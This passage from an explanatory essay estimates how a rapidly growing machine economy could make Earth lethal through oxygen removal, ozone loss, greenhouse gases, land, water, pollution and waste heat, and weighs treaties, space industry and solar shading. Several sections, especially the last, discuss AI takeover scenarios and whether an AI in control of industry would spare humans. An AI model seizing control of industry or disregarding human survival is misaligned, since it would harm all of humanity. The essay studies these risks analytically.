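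When metal rusts, it takes up oxygen, but only as much as refining removed from the ore. Iron ore is iron combined with oxygen, and aluminium ore and the sand used to make silicon also contain oxygen. A plant that refines iron with electricity can release this oxygen into the air, about 0.43 tonnes for every tonne of iron. If all the iron later rusts, it takes back the same amount. In a blast furnace, the oxygen leaves combined with carbon from coal, so smelting the iron and letting it rust uses only as much oxygen as burning that coal would. An economy that kept building metal machines with clean power would add oxygen to the air until the machines corroded.

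Suffocating everyone would require removing at least half of the oxygen in the air. Tens of thousands of people live in La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town more than 5,000 metres above sea level, where the oxygen pressure is little more than half that on the coast. Half of the world's oxygen is 600,000 billion tonnes, about 35 times what the 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would consume. Ordinary fires could not remove that much, however much fuel there was, because they go out when oxygen falls to about 15% of the air. Breathing that air at sea level would be like living at 2,800 metres today.

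Only a deliberate programme could remove so much oxygen. Suppose an AI extracted it and stored it as a liquid to stop its machines from rusting. Plants that do this now use around 1.5 megajoules per kilogram. At that rate, removing half the atmosphere's oxygen would take about 1,400 years of humanity's present energy use. An economy with ten times as much energy could supply that in 140 years while warming the planet by only about 0.3 K. The harder part would be processing most of the atmosphere and then keeping 500,000 cubic kilometres of very cold liquid from boiling away. That is more than 20 times the volume of Lake Baikal, which holds more water than any other freshwater lake.

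An AI trying to prevent rust could paint its machines or fill sealed buildings with nitrogen much more easily than it could remove the world's oxygen. Removing the oxygen would make sense only if the AI aimed to kill everything that breathes, and it would have faster ways to do that.

### Ozone

The ozone layer, roughly 15 to 50 km up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages skin, eyes and plants. It is still recovering from damage by chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that governments began banning in the late 1980s, and remains about 2% thinner than it was before. Unlike most polluting machines, rockets release exhaust directly into the layer. Undark's *As Rocket Launches Increase, They May Be Polluting the Skies* (2026) reports about 320 launches in 2025. Christopher Maloney, an atmospheric scientist at the US agency NOAA, told the magazine that the effects so far have been "negligible"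 compared with other pollution.

Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, modelled much heavier rocket traffic. With 2,040 launches a year, ozone between 60° north and 60° south thinned by 0.29%. Springtime ozone over Antarctica fell by 3.9%, but the Antarctic result varied too much to rule out no change. With 884 launches a year, the loss between 60° north and 60° south was 0.17%, which could also have been chance. Most of the damage came from chlorine and soot. Solid-fuel boosters release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Most rocket fuels produce soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere, speeding up the reactions that break ozone down.

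Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Rocket-Emitted Chlorine on Stratospheric Ozone*, studied only chlorine. They multiplied the emissions from the 97 successful launches of 2019 by 10, 52 and 120. The 52-fold increase, equivalent to about 5,000 launches a year, removed 0.23% of the ozone outside the polar regions. The loss grew in proportion to the chlorine, which gives some basis for estimating the effect of more launches.

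A thousand times as many launches as in 2025 would be 320,000 a year, or one every 100 seconds. If ozone loss stayed proportional to the number of launches, the ozone layer would thin by 15% based on Li's result, or by 45% based on Revell's, which includes soot. These estimates are crude. The 45% figure could be anywhere from 6% to 85% within Revell's range of uncertainty, and 320,000 launches is 27 times the highest number Li and colleagues tested.

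The choice of fuel could change the result completely. Solid fuel appears to do the most damage to ozone (Stanley, 2026, *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth’s Ozone Layer*). The largest new rockets burn methane, which releases no chlorine and probably less soot than kerosene, so an economy could launch far more of them before doing the same damage.

Satellites also do damage when they burn up at the end of their lives, because they are mostly aluminium, which turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide. The American Geophysical Union's press release *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole* reports that planned satellite networks would release about 360 tonnes of these oxides a year, 646% above the natural level. The particles may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, according to Space.com's *Satellite megaconstellations threaten ozone layer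 recovery, study confirms*, so today's measurements would not yet show their full effect.

Companies want to put AI data centres in orbit. Pultarova (2026) reports in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* that these companies' plans would mean a hundred times as many satellites going up and burning up. Van Berkel (2026) notes in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that NOAA scientists have modelled 10,000 tonnes of falling satellites a year, whereas Elon Musk's goal for orbital computing implies 1 to 10 million tonnes.

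Nobody is sure whether the oxides would do the ozone layer more harm than good. In the NOAA simulation, they warmed the air high above the poles by about 1.5 K, which should shrink the Antarctic ozone hole, but NOAA says their effect on ozone chemistry is still unclear. Revell and colleagues cite a simulation in which 5 million tonnes of alumina (aluminium oxide) a year thinned the layer by 10%. Space.com reports estimates that about a fifth of a satellite's mass becomes oxide, so Musk's goal would produce 0.2 to 2 million tonnes of it a year. If ozone loss is proportional to the amount of oxide, that would remove 0.4 to 4% of the ozone, perhaps enough to undo the layer's recovery.

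Even the 45% loss would probably not kill everyone. Each 1% of ozone lost adds slightly more than 1% to the ultraviolet light that burns skin, so the dose would roughly double. People in the high Andes already live with ultraviolet levels more than twice the summer peak in northern Europe. Cancers and blindness would increase everywhere, but clothing, roofs and ordinary window glass block most of the harmful light. The greater danger is to crops and the plankton that support marine food chains, and no one has tested how whole ecosystems would respond to decades of such doses.

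Rocket soot also warms the planet. Ryan and colleagues calculated in *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions* (2022) that a decade of launches at the 2019 rate would cause a forcing of 0.0039 W/m². A thousand times that forcing would be about 4 W/m², more than the forcing from all human greenhouse gas emissions so far. Much of that heat would stay in the stratosphere, though, and the soot would settle out within a few years if launches stopped.

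### Which would need the least growth

The table lists the four changes in order of how much industrial growth each would need to become lethal, from least to most. The last refuge is the hardest test, so it gives the worst likely result.

| Change | Growth needed | Time needed | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | None | 500 years at today's rate, 15 if burning doubles every two years | 6–10 K of warming, or 14–18 K if low clouds break up |
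| Fluorinated gases | 500-fold for refrigerants or 1,000-fold for chip making, without abatement | A few decades for refrigerants, 90–300 years for chips | 15 K or more, with no clear upper limit |
| Ozone loss | More than 1,000-fold for launches | Years to decades | Severe damage to crops and health, probably not extinction |
| Oxygen loss | No growth would do it by accident | More than a century if deliberate | Death of everyone, but only if something set out to remove the oxygen |

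Carbon dioxide comes first because people could release enough to kill on a huge scale without any growth. Whether it could make even the last refuge uninhabitable depends on clouds and on how much fuel is accessible. Fluorinated gases come second, and are the only one of the four threats that could clearly make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Ozone loss would probably leave survivors, and an accidental loss of oxygen would hardly be noticeable.

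Whether greenhouse gases or loss of oxygen would kill people before waste heat did depends on how the machine economy gets its energy and what it makes. If it ran on coal and gas, carbon dioxide would do most of the damage, and the fuel would run out before waste heat could stay lethal for long. If it ran on nuclear power and consisted mostly of computers, fluorinated gases could become lethal before waste heat did, unless the factories captured them. With nuclear power and clean factories, the air would stay much as it is now, and waste heat would become lethal first.

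## Whether land, food and water would run out first

A machine economy that ran on solar power would take over people's farmland long before its heat became lethal. One that ran on reactors would need far less land, but its heat would still damage harvests before it killed people directly. In either case, people could starve even though there was more than enough energy to produce their food, so the outcome would depend heavily on who controlled that energy.

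### The land that solar power needs

A solar farm produces much less electricity per square metre than a panel does, because the rows are spaced to avoid shading each other and the farm also needs roads and fences. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) used records from more than 600 solar farms and found that they typically turn only about 5% of the sunlight on their land into electricity, although the cells convert nearly 20% of the light that reaches them.

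Estimates of a solar farm's average output over day, night and all seasons range from about 5 to 14 W/m². *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) uses 5.4 W/m². *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) covers 736 American plants outlined on satellite images, and its figures for 2019 work out at 11 to 13 W/m². Those figures include only the area that the rows of panels occupy, which was 69% of the leased land at one site in Nevada. Counting all the leased land would reduce the yield to about 8 W/m².

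Other surveys measure solar plants' capacity, meaning their output in full sun, which is several times their average output. A study of 719 sites in the western United States found 24.7 W of capacity per square metre of the whole site, according to pv magazine USA (2025). American solar plants produce about a quarter of their capacity on average, so the output is roughly 6 W/m². *Global land and solar energy relationships for sustainability* gives a world average of 56.8 W of capacity per square metre, or roughly 9 to 14 W/m² of average output.

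Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and people farm about a third of it. The table shows how much land it would take to supply three levels of power. The last column uses the same assumption as the earlier example of solar heating, that each watt of electricity adds one watt of heat to the planet.

| Solar power | Multiple of present energy use | Share of land at 5 W/m² | At 10 W/m² | At 20 W/m² | Eventual warming |
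|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 5 | 13% | 7% | 3% | 0.15 K |
| 500 TW | 25 | 67% | 33% | 17% | 0.75 K |
| 1,000 TW | 50 | 133% | 67% | 33% | 1.5 K |

At a power density of 10 W/m², 500 TW would take up as much land as all the world's farmland, while warming the planet by less than 1 K. Reaching 8,000 TW, the level at which waste heat would probably make large regions lethal, would take more than five times Earth's land area, or nearly three times at 20 W/m².

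Serious hunger could start well before 500 TW, because most farmland is pasture. Cropland covers only about a tenth of all land, enough for roughly 160 TW of solar power. But 36% of the calories in the world's crops feed animals and another 9% go to biofuels and other uses, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). If people ate those crops instead, they would have about 70% more food, so they could lose around 40% of cropland and still have as many calories as now.

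Energy production threatens the food supply only if the economy keeps growing far beyond what people use. Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that solar farms on 3% of the land could give 10 billion people a high standard of living. Sarah Marie Jordaan, who led the survey of western American sites, says in McGill University's *Making solar power's land use more efficient* that even rapid solar growth to reach net-zero emissions needs "a negligible amount of land globally".

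### Deserts, seas and reactors

A machine economy could spare farmland for a while by building in deserts. Deserts outside Antarctica cover 35 million square kilometres, according to *One hundred percent renewable energy generation in 2030* (2021). At the panel density and average output in that paper, solar panels covering them could supply about 380 TW, 19 times present energy use. Solar power now averages about 0.3 TW worldwide, so if it doubled every two years, panels would fill the deserts in a little over 20 years. Two to three years after that, they would also have covered an area equal to all the world's farmland.

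However, solar companies already build on farmland while desert is still available. pv magazine USA reports that 38% of the western American sites used to be cropland. Fields are already flat and cleared, and often have roads and power lines nearby. They also earn far more as solar farms. Bolinger and Bolinger's figures imply that a hectare of panels produces about 1 gigawatt-hour a year, worth $30,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, worth perhaps $800. Panels cost much more than seed and fertiliser, but a solar company can often still outbid a farmer. Farmers can grow some crops between the rows, since panels laid flat would cover only 25 to 50% of the ground. An owner who cared only about electricity would have little reason to leave room for crops.

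Solar panels at sea would take no farmland and add little heat. But they would shade the plankton that fish depend on, and nobody has shown that such panels could survive storms and salt for decades. At 10 W/m², panels covering the entire ocean would supply about 3,600 TW. Covering all the land as well would raise the total to only about 5,100 TW.

Nuclear power would change the result most. A one-gigawatt station on a site of 3 square kilometres produces more than 300 W/m². If reactors turned a third of their heat into electricity, an economy that released 8,000 TW of heat would have about 2,700 TW of electricity, and its power stations would cover about 5% of the land. Data centres and factories that used 250 W/m² would cover another 7%, and all of this would fit inside the deserts. Fusion plants might need about as much space, but nobody has built one that produces electricity.

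Reactors would therefore end the shortage of land, but not necessarily hunger. Waste heat of 2,000 TW would eventually warm the planet by about 3 K, and 4,000 TW by about 6 K. That much warming would badly damage tropical crops, while healthy people in most places could still survive outdoors. People who depended on crops grown outdoors would probably go hungry before the heat killed them.

### Fresh water

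Rivers carry about 40,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, and people take about a tenth as much in total, mostly for farming. A machine economy would need water mainly for cooling. If it got rid of all its heat by evaporating fresh water, then at 300 TW it would use as much water as people now take, and at about 3,000 TW it would use as much as all the rivers carry. Both power levels are well below the level at which the heat itself would be lethal.

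Machines could be cooled with seawater or air instead of fresh water. People could also replace river water with desalinated seawater, which takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre to produce. Replacing all the fresh water that people take would need about 1.6 TW, or 8% of present energy use, plus the energy for pumping it inland. In an economy with abundant energy, the supply of fresh water is therefore limited by cost rather than quantity. A poor farming district far from the sea could still run dry if machine owners took its river water and nobody paid to replace it.

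### Mining

Material extraction has grown from 30 billion tonnes a year in 1970 to 106 billion, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. The total includes crops, timber, fuels, metals, sand and gravel. The panel, which the UN Environment Programme hosts, expects extraction to grow another 60% by 2060 if policies don't change. Extraction has doubled roughly every 28 years, so ten more doublings at that pace would take almost three centuries.

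After ten doublings, people or machines would extract about 110 trillion tonnes a year, equal to a 27 cm layer of rock from all the land on Earth. Mines now cover about 100,000 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the land. If their area grew in proportion to extraction, they would cover two-thirds of the land. Deeper mines would take up less land, and today's extraction total includes crops, which a machine economy would not need. But mining on this scale would still compete with farming.

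Most common materials are too abundant to limit growth. Ordinary rock is roughly 28% silicon, 8% aluminium and 5% iron, so the limits are the energy and equipment needed to extract these elements. Researchers quoted in pv magazine Australia's *Solar may cover the world's electricity demand with 0.3% of its land* (2023) think raw materials might restrict thin-film panels but not the silicon panels that make up 95% of the market.

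Land and sunlight are firmer limits than minerals for an economy that stays on Earth, because no amount of spending can increase the planet's land area or the sunlight that falls on it. Oil and rich ores also exist in fixed amounts, but machines could use substitutes. Copper can be extracted from ordinary rock too, though such rock contains only about 50 grams per tonne. Matching current mine production this way would require processing about 460 billion tonnes of rock a year, more than four times all the material people now extract.

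### Toxic waste

Companies have registered more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for sale, and nobody has thoroughly tested most of them for harm. Mines also leave around 10 billion tonnes a year of tailings, finely ground waste rock that is often wet and sometimes rich in arsenic or heavy metals. Companies usually store tailings behind dams. One of these dams collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2019 and killed 270 people.

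Pollution contributes to about 9 million deaths a year, mostly through dirty air. The International Resource Panel attributes 40% of the health damage from air pollution to extracting and processing resources. The world's population still grows by about 70 million a year, and at present birth rates, deaths from pollution would have to increase about ninefold to stop that growth. If industry and pollution deaths both increased a thousandfold, more people would die each year than are alive, which is impossible. We therefore can't predict what would happen by simply multiplying today's deaths.

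No one seems to have estimated how much industrial poison would cause human extinction. Waste heat is easier to bound, because a watt adds the same amount of energy whatever machine releases it. Poisons differ in how they spread, how long they last and what dose harms people, and they can be more harmful together.

How much harm a poison could do is hard to estimate, even for one as well understood as arsenic. About 400,000 tonnes of dissolved arsenic a year would bring all the world's rivers up to the World Health Organization's guideline limit for drinking water, 10 micrograms per litre. Industry now produces roughly 50,000 tonnes a year. If that grew a thousandfold and all of it dissolved in rivers, the water would contain more than 100 times the limit, and drinking it for years would kill many people. But most of the arsenic would probably stay in solid waste, and people could filter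 water or collect rain. The harm depends far more on how well waste sites contain the arsenic than on how much industry produces.

Distance gives people only partial protection from industrial chemicals. People in some Arctic communities have high levels of them in their bodies because the chemicals travel north and build up in the seals and whales they eat. A long-lasting chemical that reduced fertility could shrink the population everywhere without poisoning anyone outright. Nobody can rule this out for all future chemicals, but the possibility is too vague to support a prediction of extinction.

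### Feeding people without normal farming

Research on how people might eat after losing most of their harvests has mainly considered nuclear war and volcanic eruptions. García Martínez and colleagues report that staple crop production could fall by about 90% in the worst year of a severe nuclear winter, when soot would block sunlight. The world's food stocks would last around six months. If people did not adapt, they would have about 15% of the calories they need. Eating animal feed and biofuel crops, rationing, managing stocks and wasting less could raise that to 51%.

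Other foods could make up for lost harvests. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot. They included cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from methane-eating bacteria. In their model, producing these foods quickly and keeping trade open could feed everyone. They warn that poor preparation, conflict or economic collapse would make the outcome worse.

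A growing machine economy could occupy land permanently, unlike a nuclear winter, which eventually ends. People would then need food that takes up hardly any land. In the system that Leger and colleagues describe, solar panels power equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Bacteria grow on the hydrogen, using carbon dioxide from the air, and a factory separates their protein from substances that can cause gout. About 0.4% of the sunlight ends up as food energy, which is enough for one sunny hectare to supply protein for more than 500 people, compared with about 40 for a hectare of soybeans. The bacteria also need about a hundredth as much water as crops, and the panels can stand in a desert.

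On these figures, protein for everyone alive would take about 160,000 square kilometres, or 0.1% of Earth's land, and 1.6 TW of electricity. Protein would provide about 15% of the calories people need. If factories could make the rest as efficiently, all human food would take about 10 TW, half of the world's present energy use, and less than 1% of the land. Nuclear reactors could supply the same power without sunlight.

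This calculation is optimistic. The growth figures come from laboratories, and the energy total leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. Animals have done well on diets containing up to about half microbial protein, but people also need fats, carbohydrates and vitamins. Leger and colleagues estimate a cost of $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein, compared with about $1 for protein from soybean meal. Existential Crunch's *Resilient foods* points out that industrial foods also require working infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

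### Who controls the energy

The 10 TW needed for food would be 2% of the output of an economy whose solar farms covered an area equal to all farmland, and about 0.1% of the output of an 8,000 TW economy. Such an economy could easily feed everyone, so famine would mean that those in charge had chosen other uses for the power and that hungry people could not buy or take what they needed.

Crops that could feed people already go to other uses. García Martínez and colleagues report that the United States turned enough maize into fuel in 2022 to meet the calorie needs of about 600 million people. Many biofuel laws require a fixed volume of fuel even when harvests are poor, which can leave less for food. Argentina grows enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population, but after animal feed and biofuels, the remaining food is enough for 110 million.

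People who kept their farms could also lose much of their harvest if they could no longer get industrial supplies. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that yields would fall by 35% for rice and 48% for maize without artificial fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. A company could therefore cause hunger without seizing any farmland, by outbidding farmers for the fuel and fertiliser they rely on.

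Binder thinks the main limits on human prosperity in an automated economy would be political. He warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but oil money already lets some rulers ignore their people.

Each person's share of the 10 TW is about 1,250 W, roughly the output of 130 square metres of solar farm, or half the area of a tennis court. Secure rights to that much power, and to the factories that turn it into food, could keep a person alive after farmland was gone, but someone without those rights could starve even where solar farms were still producing power.

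## Whether the growth would be stopped, moved into space or made safe for people

Governments have shut down a dangerous industry before, so a machine economy does not have to grow until it kills everyone. But governments might fail to agree on a limit, or people might lose control of industry. Human survival would then depend on whether the machines had reasons of their own to limit the heat they produce, build away from Earth, or protect people from the damage.

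### Treaties and competition

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other gases that destroy ozone. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of these gases has fallen by about 99%. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that replaced many of the banned gases but strongly warm the planet. Most countries that join have to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons by 80 to 85% by the late 2040s, which should prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

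The protocol dealt with competition by barring its members from trading the controlled gases with countries outside the treaty, so a country gained little by staying out. Rich members also help poorer ones pay for new equipment. Cheating proved hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. A machine economy large enough to heat the planet would be much easier to detect than a few factories using CFC-11 to make foam.

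However, the makers of chlorofluorocarbons could sell a substitute, whereas a treaty on waste heat would have to limit energy use itself, because nearly all energy ends up as heat. Climate policy is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. Carbon dioxide emissions from fuel have risen by more than half since governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992. But researchers now expect under 3 °C of warming by 2100, down from nearly 4 °C before the Paris Agreement of 2015, partly because solar panels became much cheaper.

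Binder argues that countries could not refuse explosive growth for long. Almost any country could build an automated economy, and the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and countries would always be tempted to adopt it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might win an industrial race after losing the race to AGI.

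This is a strong argument against a ban on growth, but keeping Earth habitable would not require one. A worldwide limit of 400 TW would let energy use grow 20-fold while warming the planet by only about 0.6 K. Countries could become very rich and build huge arsenals within that limit. They would still fight over their shares and be tempted to cheat. But waste heat would be worst near a country's own factories, while carbon dioxide spreads evenly around the world, so each country would have more reason to limit its waste heat than its carbon dioxide.

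Time might be a bigger problem than incentives. Energy use would have to double a little more than four times to get from 400 TW to 8,000 TW. Governments would have almost nine years to enforce the limit after industry first broke it if each doubling took two years, and about four years if each took one. Rich countries took about nine years to end production of chlorofluorocarbons after signing the Montreal Protocol.

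A treaty would be useless if the governments that signed it no longer controlled the factories. AI systems could agree on limits among themselves and might enforce them better than governments do, but they would limit the heat only if it harmed something they cared about.

### What heat costs the machines

Machines would have some reason to keep the planet cool, because computing takes more energy at higher temperatures. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

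k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the computer's temperature in kelvin, ln 2 is about 0.69, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 288 K, the minimum is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. It rises in proportion to temperature, so 12 K of warming would raise it by about 4%.

Today's chips use at least thousands of times the Landauer minimum, so ordinary energy losses affect them more than that minimum does. Transistors leak more current when they are hot, and power stations are less efficient in warmer surroundings. For example, a plant with steam at 600 K can turn at most 50% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 300 K, and 48% when they are at 312 K.

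None of these costs would stop growth at a temperature people could survive. If a machine economy doubled in size and the extra heat made each machine 10% less productive, total output would still rise by 80%. The same holds for perfect computers running at Landauer's limit. Using the heat balance from earlier, the number of bits that computers on each square metre could erase every second is:

N = (τσT⁴ − 238)/(k_B × T × ln 2)

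The amount of computing Earth can support is the waste heat its surface can radiate away at temperature T, on top of the 238 W/m² it absorbs from the Sun, divided by the energy needed per bit. The waste heat grows at least as fast as the fourth power of temperature, while the energy per bit grows only in proportion to temperature, so a hotter planet can always support more computing. Heating the surface from 300 K to 373 K, the boiling point of water, would allow about ten times the waste heat and eight times the computing.

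Chips fail when they get too hot, but this limit is too high to protect people. Ordinary processors slow down or shut off when their interior reaches about 100 °C, and some new servers can be cooled with water as warm as 45 °C. An evaporative cooling tower can typically cool water to within about 5 °C of the wet-bulb temperature. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, which would probably kill people outdoors within hours, a tower could still supply those servers with water at 40 °C. Machines built for heat could tolerate far more. NASA has run simple silicon carbide circuits at 500 °C for over a year.

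An AI might choose a lower limit, for example to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect that it could not reverse. But the oceans would start to escape into space only at about 42 K of warming, so an AI could stay well below that point and still leave people nowhere to live.

The energy saved by computing at low temperatures is a better reason to move machines into space than to cool Earth. At 3 K, the temperature of deep space, a joule could erase about 100 times as many bits as at 288 K. But very cold computers would need enormous radiators, because a surface at 30 K gives off only a ten-thousandth as much heat as one at 300 K. *On eating the sun* mentions another way to save energy, reversible computing, which doesn't erase information and so avoids the minimum energy use that Landauer's principle sets for erasure.

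### Moving industry into space

The Sun puts out nearly 50 billion times the 8,000 TW that would make large regions of Earth lethal. *On eating the sun* notes that the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An economy that kept expanding would therefore eventually do almost everything away from Earth, whatever it had done on Earth first.

Leaving Earth takes little energy. Escaping its gravity takes about 63 megajoules per kilogram, the energy in roughly 1.4 kg of petrol. Rockets waste a lot of energy, and a large methane rocket burns about 500 megajoules of fuel for every kilogram it puts into low orbit. A solar-powered satellite that produced 100 W per kilogram would still generate the energy used to launch it in about two months.

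AI companies have begun planning to move computing into space. Elon Musk wrote in February 2026 that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with each tonne supplying 100 kW for computing, would add 100 GW of capacity annually. All the world's data centres now draw about 55 GW on average. Musk's company SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million such satellites. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and the start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia AI processor into orbit in November 2025. As of late 2026, orbital computing still consists of plans and small experiments. Even if it grew by 100 GW a year, it would take 200 years to match humanity's present energy use.

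A machine economy could build faster than that, but its industry on Earth would start out far larger than its industry in space. Suppose it landed a 100 MW factory on the Moon, where escaping gravity takes less than a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as on Earth. If industry on both worlds then doubled every year, industry on Earth would reach 8,000 TW in about 9 years, and industry on the Moon would take about 26.

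Launching everything from Earth would be quicker, but the launches would also do damage. Adding 400 TW of satellites a year would mean launching 4 billion tonnes a year, or 40 million flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Less than a hundredth as many launches might be enough to thin the ozone layer severely. Electric launchers that fling cargo into space without exhaust would avoid this, but nobody has built one that can reach orbit from Earth.

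Moving only the power stations into space would not help, because any power that satellites beamed down would still end up as heat on the ground. The factories and computers that used the power would have to move as well. Computing is the easiest industry to move, because a data centre in orbit radiates its heat into space and sends back only its results, in signals that carry almost no energy.

Even with cheap access to space, an AI indifferent to people would keep building on Earth until the next factory cost less in space. By then, Earth might already be uninhabitable for humans.

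### Blocking sunlight

An economy that stayed on Earth could cool the planet by blocking sunlight. Warming Earth by 12 K would take 16 to 42 W/m² of waste heat, and offsetting that heat would require cutting the sunlight Earth absorbs by about 7 to 18%.

Volcanoes do this on a smaller scale. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turned into droplets that reflected sunlight. The eruption reduced Earth's heating by about 3 W/m² at its peak and cooled the planet by roughly 0.5 °C for a year or two. Offsetting 16 W/m² would mean constantly maintaining more than five times that peak effect. This would take more than five times as much sulphur, because crowded droplets merge into larger ones that reflect less light and fall sooner.

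A shade in space, between Earth and the Sun, would need no sulphur. To block 7% of the light, it would have to cover at least 9 million square kilometres, nearly the area of China. Made of film weighing 10 grams per square metre, it would have a mass of about 90 million tonnes. An 8,000 TW economy would need 12 minutes to supply the energy to lift that mass out of Earth's gravity, or under two hours at the efficiency of a rocket. It would therefore have ample energy to launch a shade, but the shade would protect Earth only for a while. Each time waste heat doubled, the shade's area would have to double, and after four doublings even blocking all sunlight would not be enough.

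Less sunlight would also affect harvests. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) reviews the dangers of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset ordinary climate change. Some studies it cites predict larger harvests of maize, wheat and rice, because the crops would have high carbon dioxide levels without the heat. Others predict smaller groundnut harvests in India because of the dimmer light. Monsoon regions would probably get less rain.

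These studies are a poor guide to a world heated by machines. One of them assumes carbon dioxide at 800 parts per million, which produces only about a third of the 16 W/m² considered here. If the machines ran on nuclear power, crops would get less light but not the extra carbon dioxide that helps them grow. For many crops, yields fall by up to about 1% for every 1% of light lost, so the dimming alone might reduce harvests by as much as 7 to 18%. People could make up for that by feeding fewer crops to animals. Changes in rainfall are harder to predict, because sunlight warms the whole ocean while machines release heat only where they are.

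The greatest danger is that the shading might stop suddenly. Tang and Kemp explain that half of the particles would fall out of the stratosphere in about eight months, and the hidden warming would return over several years. They report that the warming would be dangerously fast if the scheme had been hiding more than about 0.3 or 0.4 °C. A scheme that hid 12 °C would be hiding 30 to 40 times that amount.

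Tang and Kemp list several events that might interrupt the spraying, including nuclear war, a pandemic, a cyberattack and a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. Such a storm would disable power grids and aircraft. Estimates of the chance of a large solar storm in the next decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%. Other researchers think governments would quickly resume spraying because it would be cheap and necessary. Tang and Kemp doubt this because governments didn't pay for enough COVID-19 vaccine, even though another 3 billion doses would have brought benefits worth at least 100 times their cost.

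If the same event also stopped the factories, Earth would cool instead. By a rough calculation, before a shield that had been offsetting 16 W/m² faded, it would cool the upper 100 metres of the ocean by about 1.5 K and the land by more. That would ruin many harvests but be much less dangerous than losing the shield while the factories kept running.

All of this assumes that somebody wants Earth to stay cool enough for people. An AI that didn't want this might still shade the planet, but it would do so to keep the planet at whatever temperature suited its equipment.

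### Whether an AI would spare people

Some researchers expect an AI in control of industry to keep people alive because it would give up so little by doing so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us*. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth liveable might delay that growth by something more like a month than a year. Christiano thought habitat damage from industry was a more plausible danger, and a much more important one, than an AI enclosing the Sun.

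Christiano worked out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people give much more than this to causes that don't benefit them, such as protecting nature or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with even a little concern for people among its goals might therefore spare them.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

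Neither of them explains how he arrived at the length of the delay, but an AI would lose very little by waiting even if they were badly wrong. The most distant galaxies that an AI could ever reach are now about 16 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, that limit moves closer by about one light-year a year, so an AI loses about one part in 5 billion of the space it could reach with each year of delay. In the lunar factory example, industry in space was 17 years behind industry on Earth in reaching 8,000 TW. Waiting those 17 years would put about three billionths of that space out of the AI's reach.

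Yudkowsky does not dispute that an AI would give up little by leaving Earth alone. His 2024 essay replies to people who think an AI would do so simply because the solar system is so large, and the billionaire in his example refuses to part with $77 because he does not care about what it would buy. Some people hope that humans could trade for their sunlight, citing the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky answers that the law doesn't guarantee anyone enough income to live on. Once cars arrived, many horses could no longer earn the cost of their hay. An AI might similarly get more out of Earth's sunlight than people could offer for it.

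He is right about trade, and about an AI that does not care about people at all. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the same answer in "To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?" A human body runs on about 100 W, so 8 billion people need 800 GW, and an AI would not spare even that unless it cared about the result. Growing food in factories would raise the figure to about 10 TW, still less than a thirty-trillionth of the Sun's output. The disagreement is therefore about what an AI would want, not whether it would have enough energy to keep people alive.

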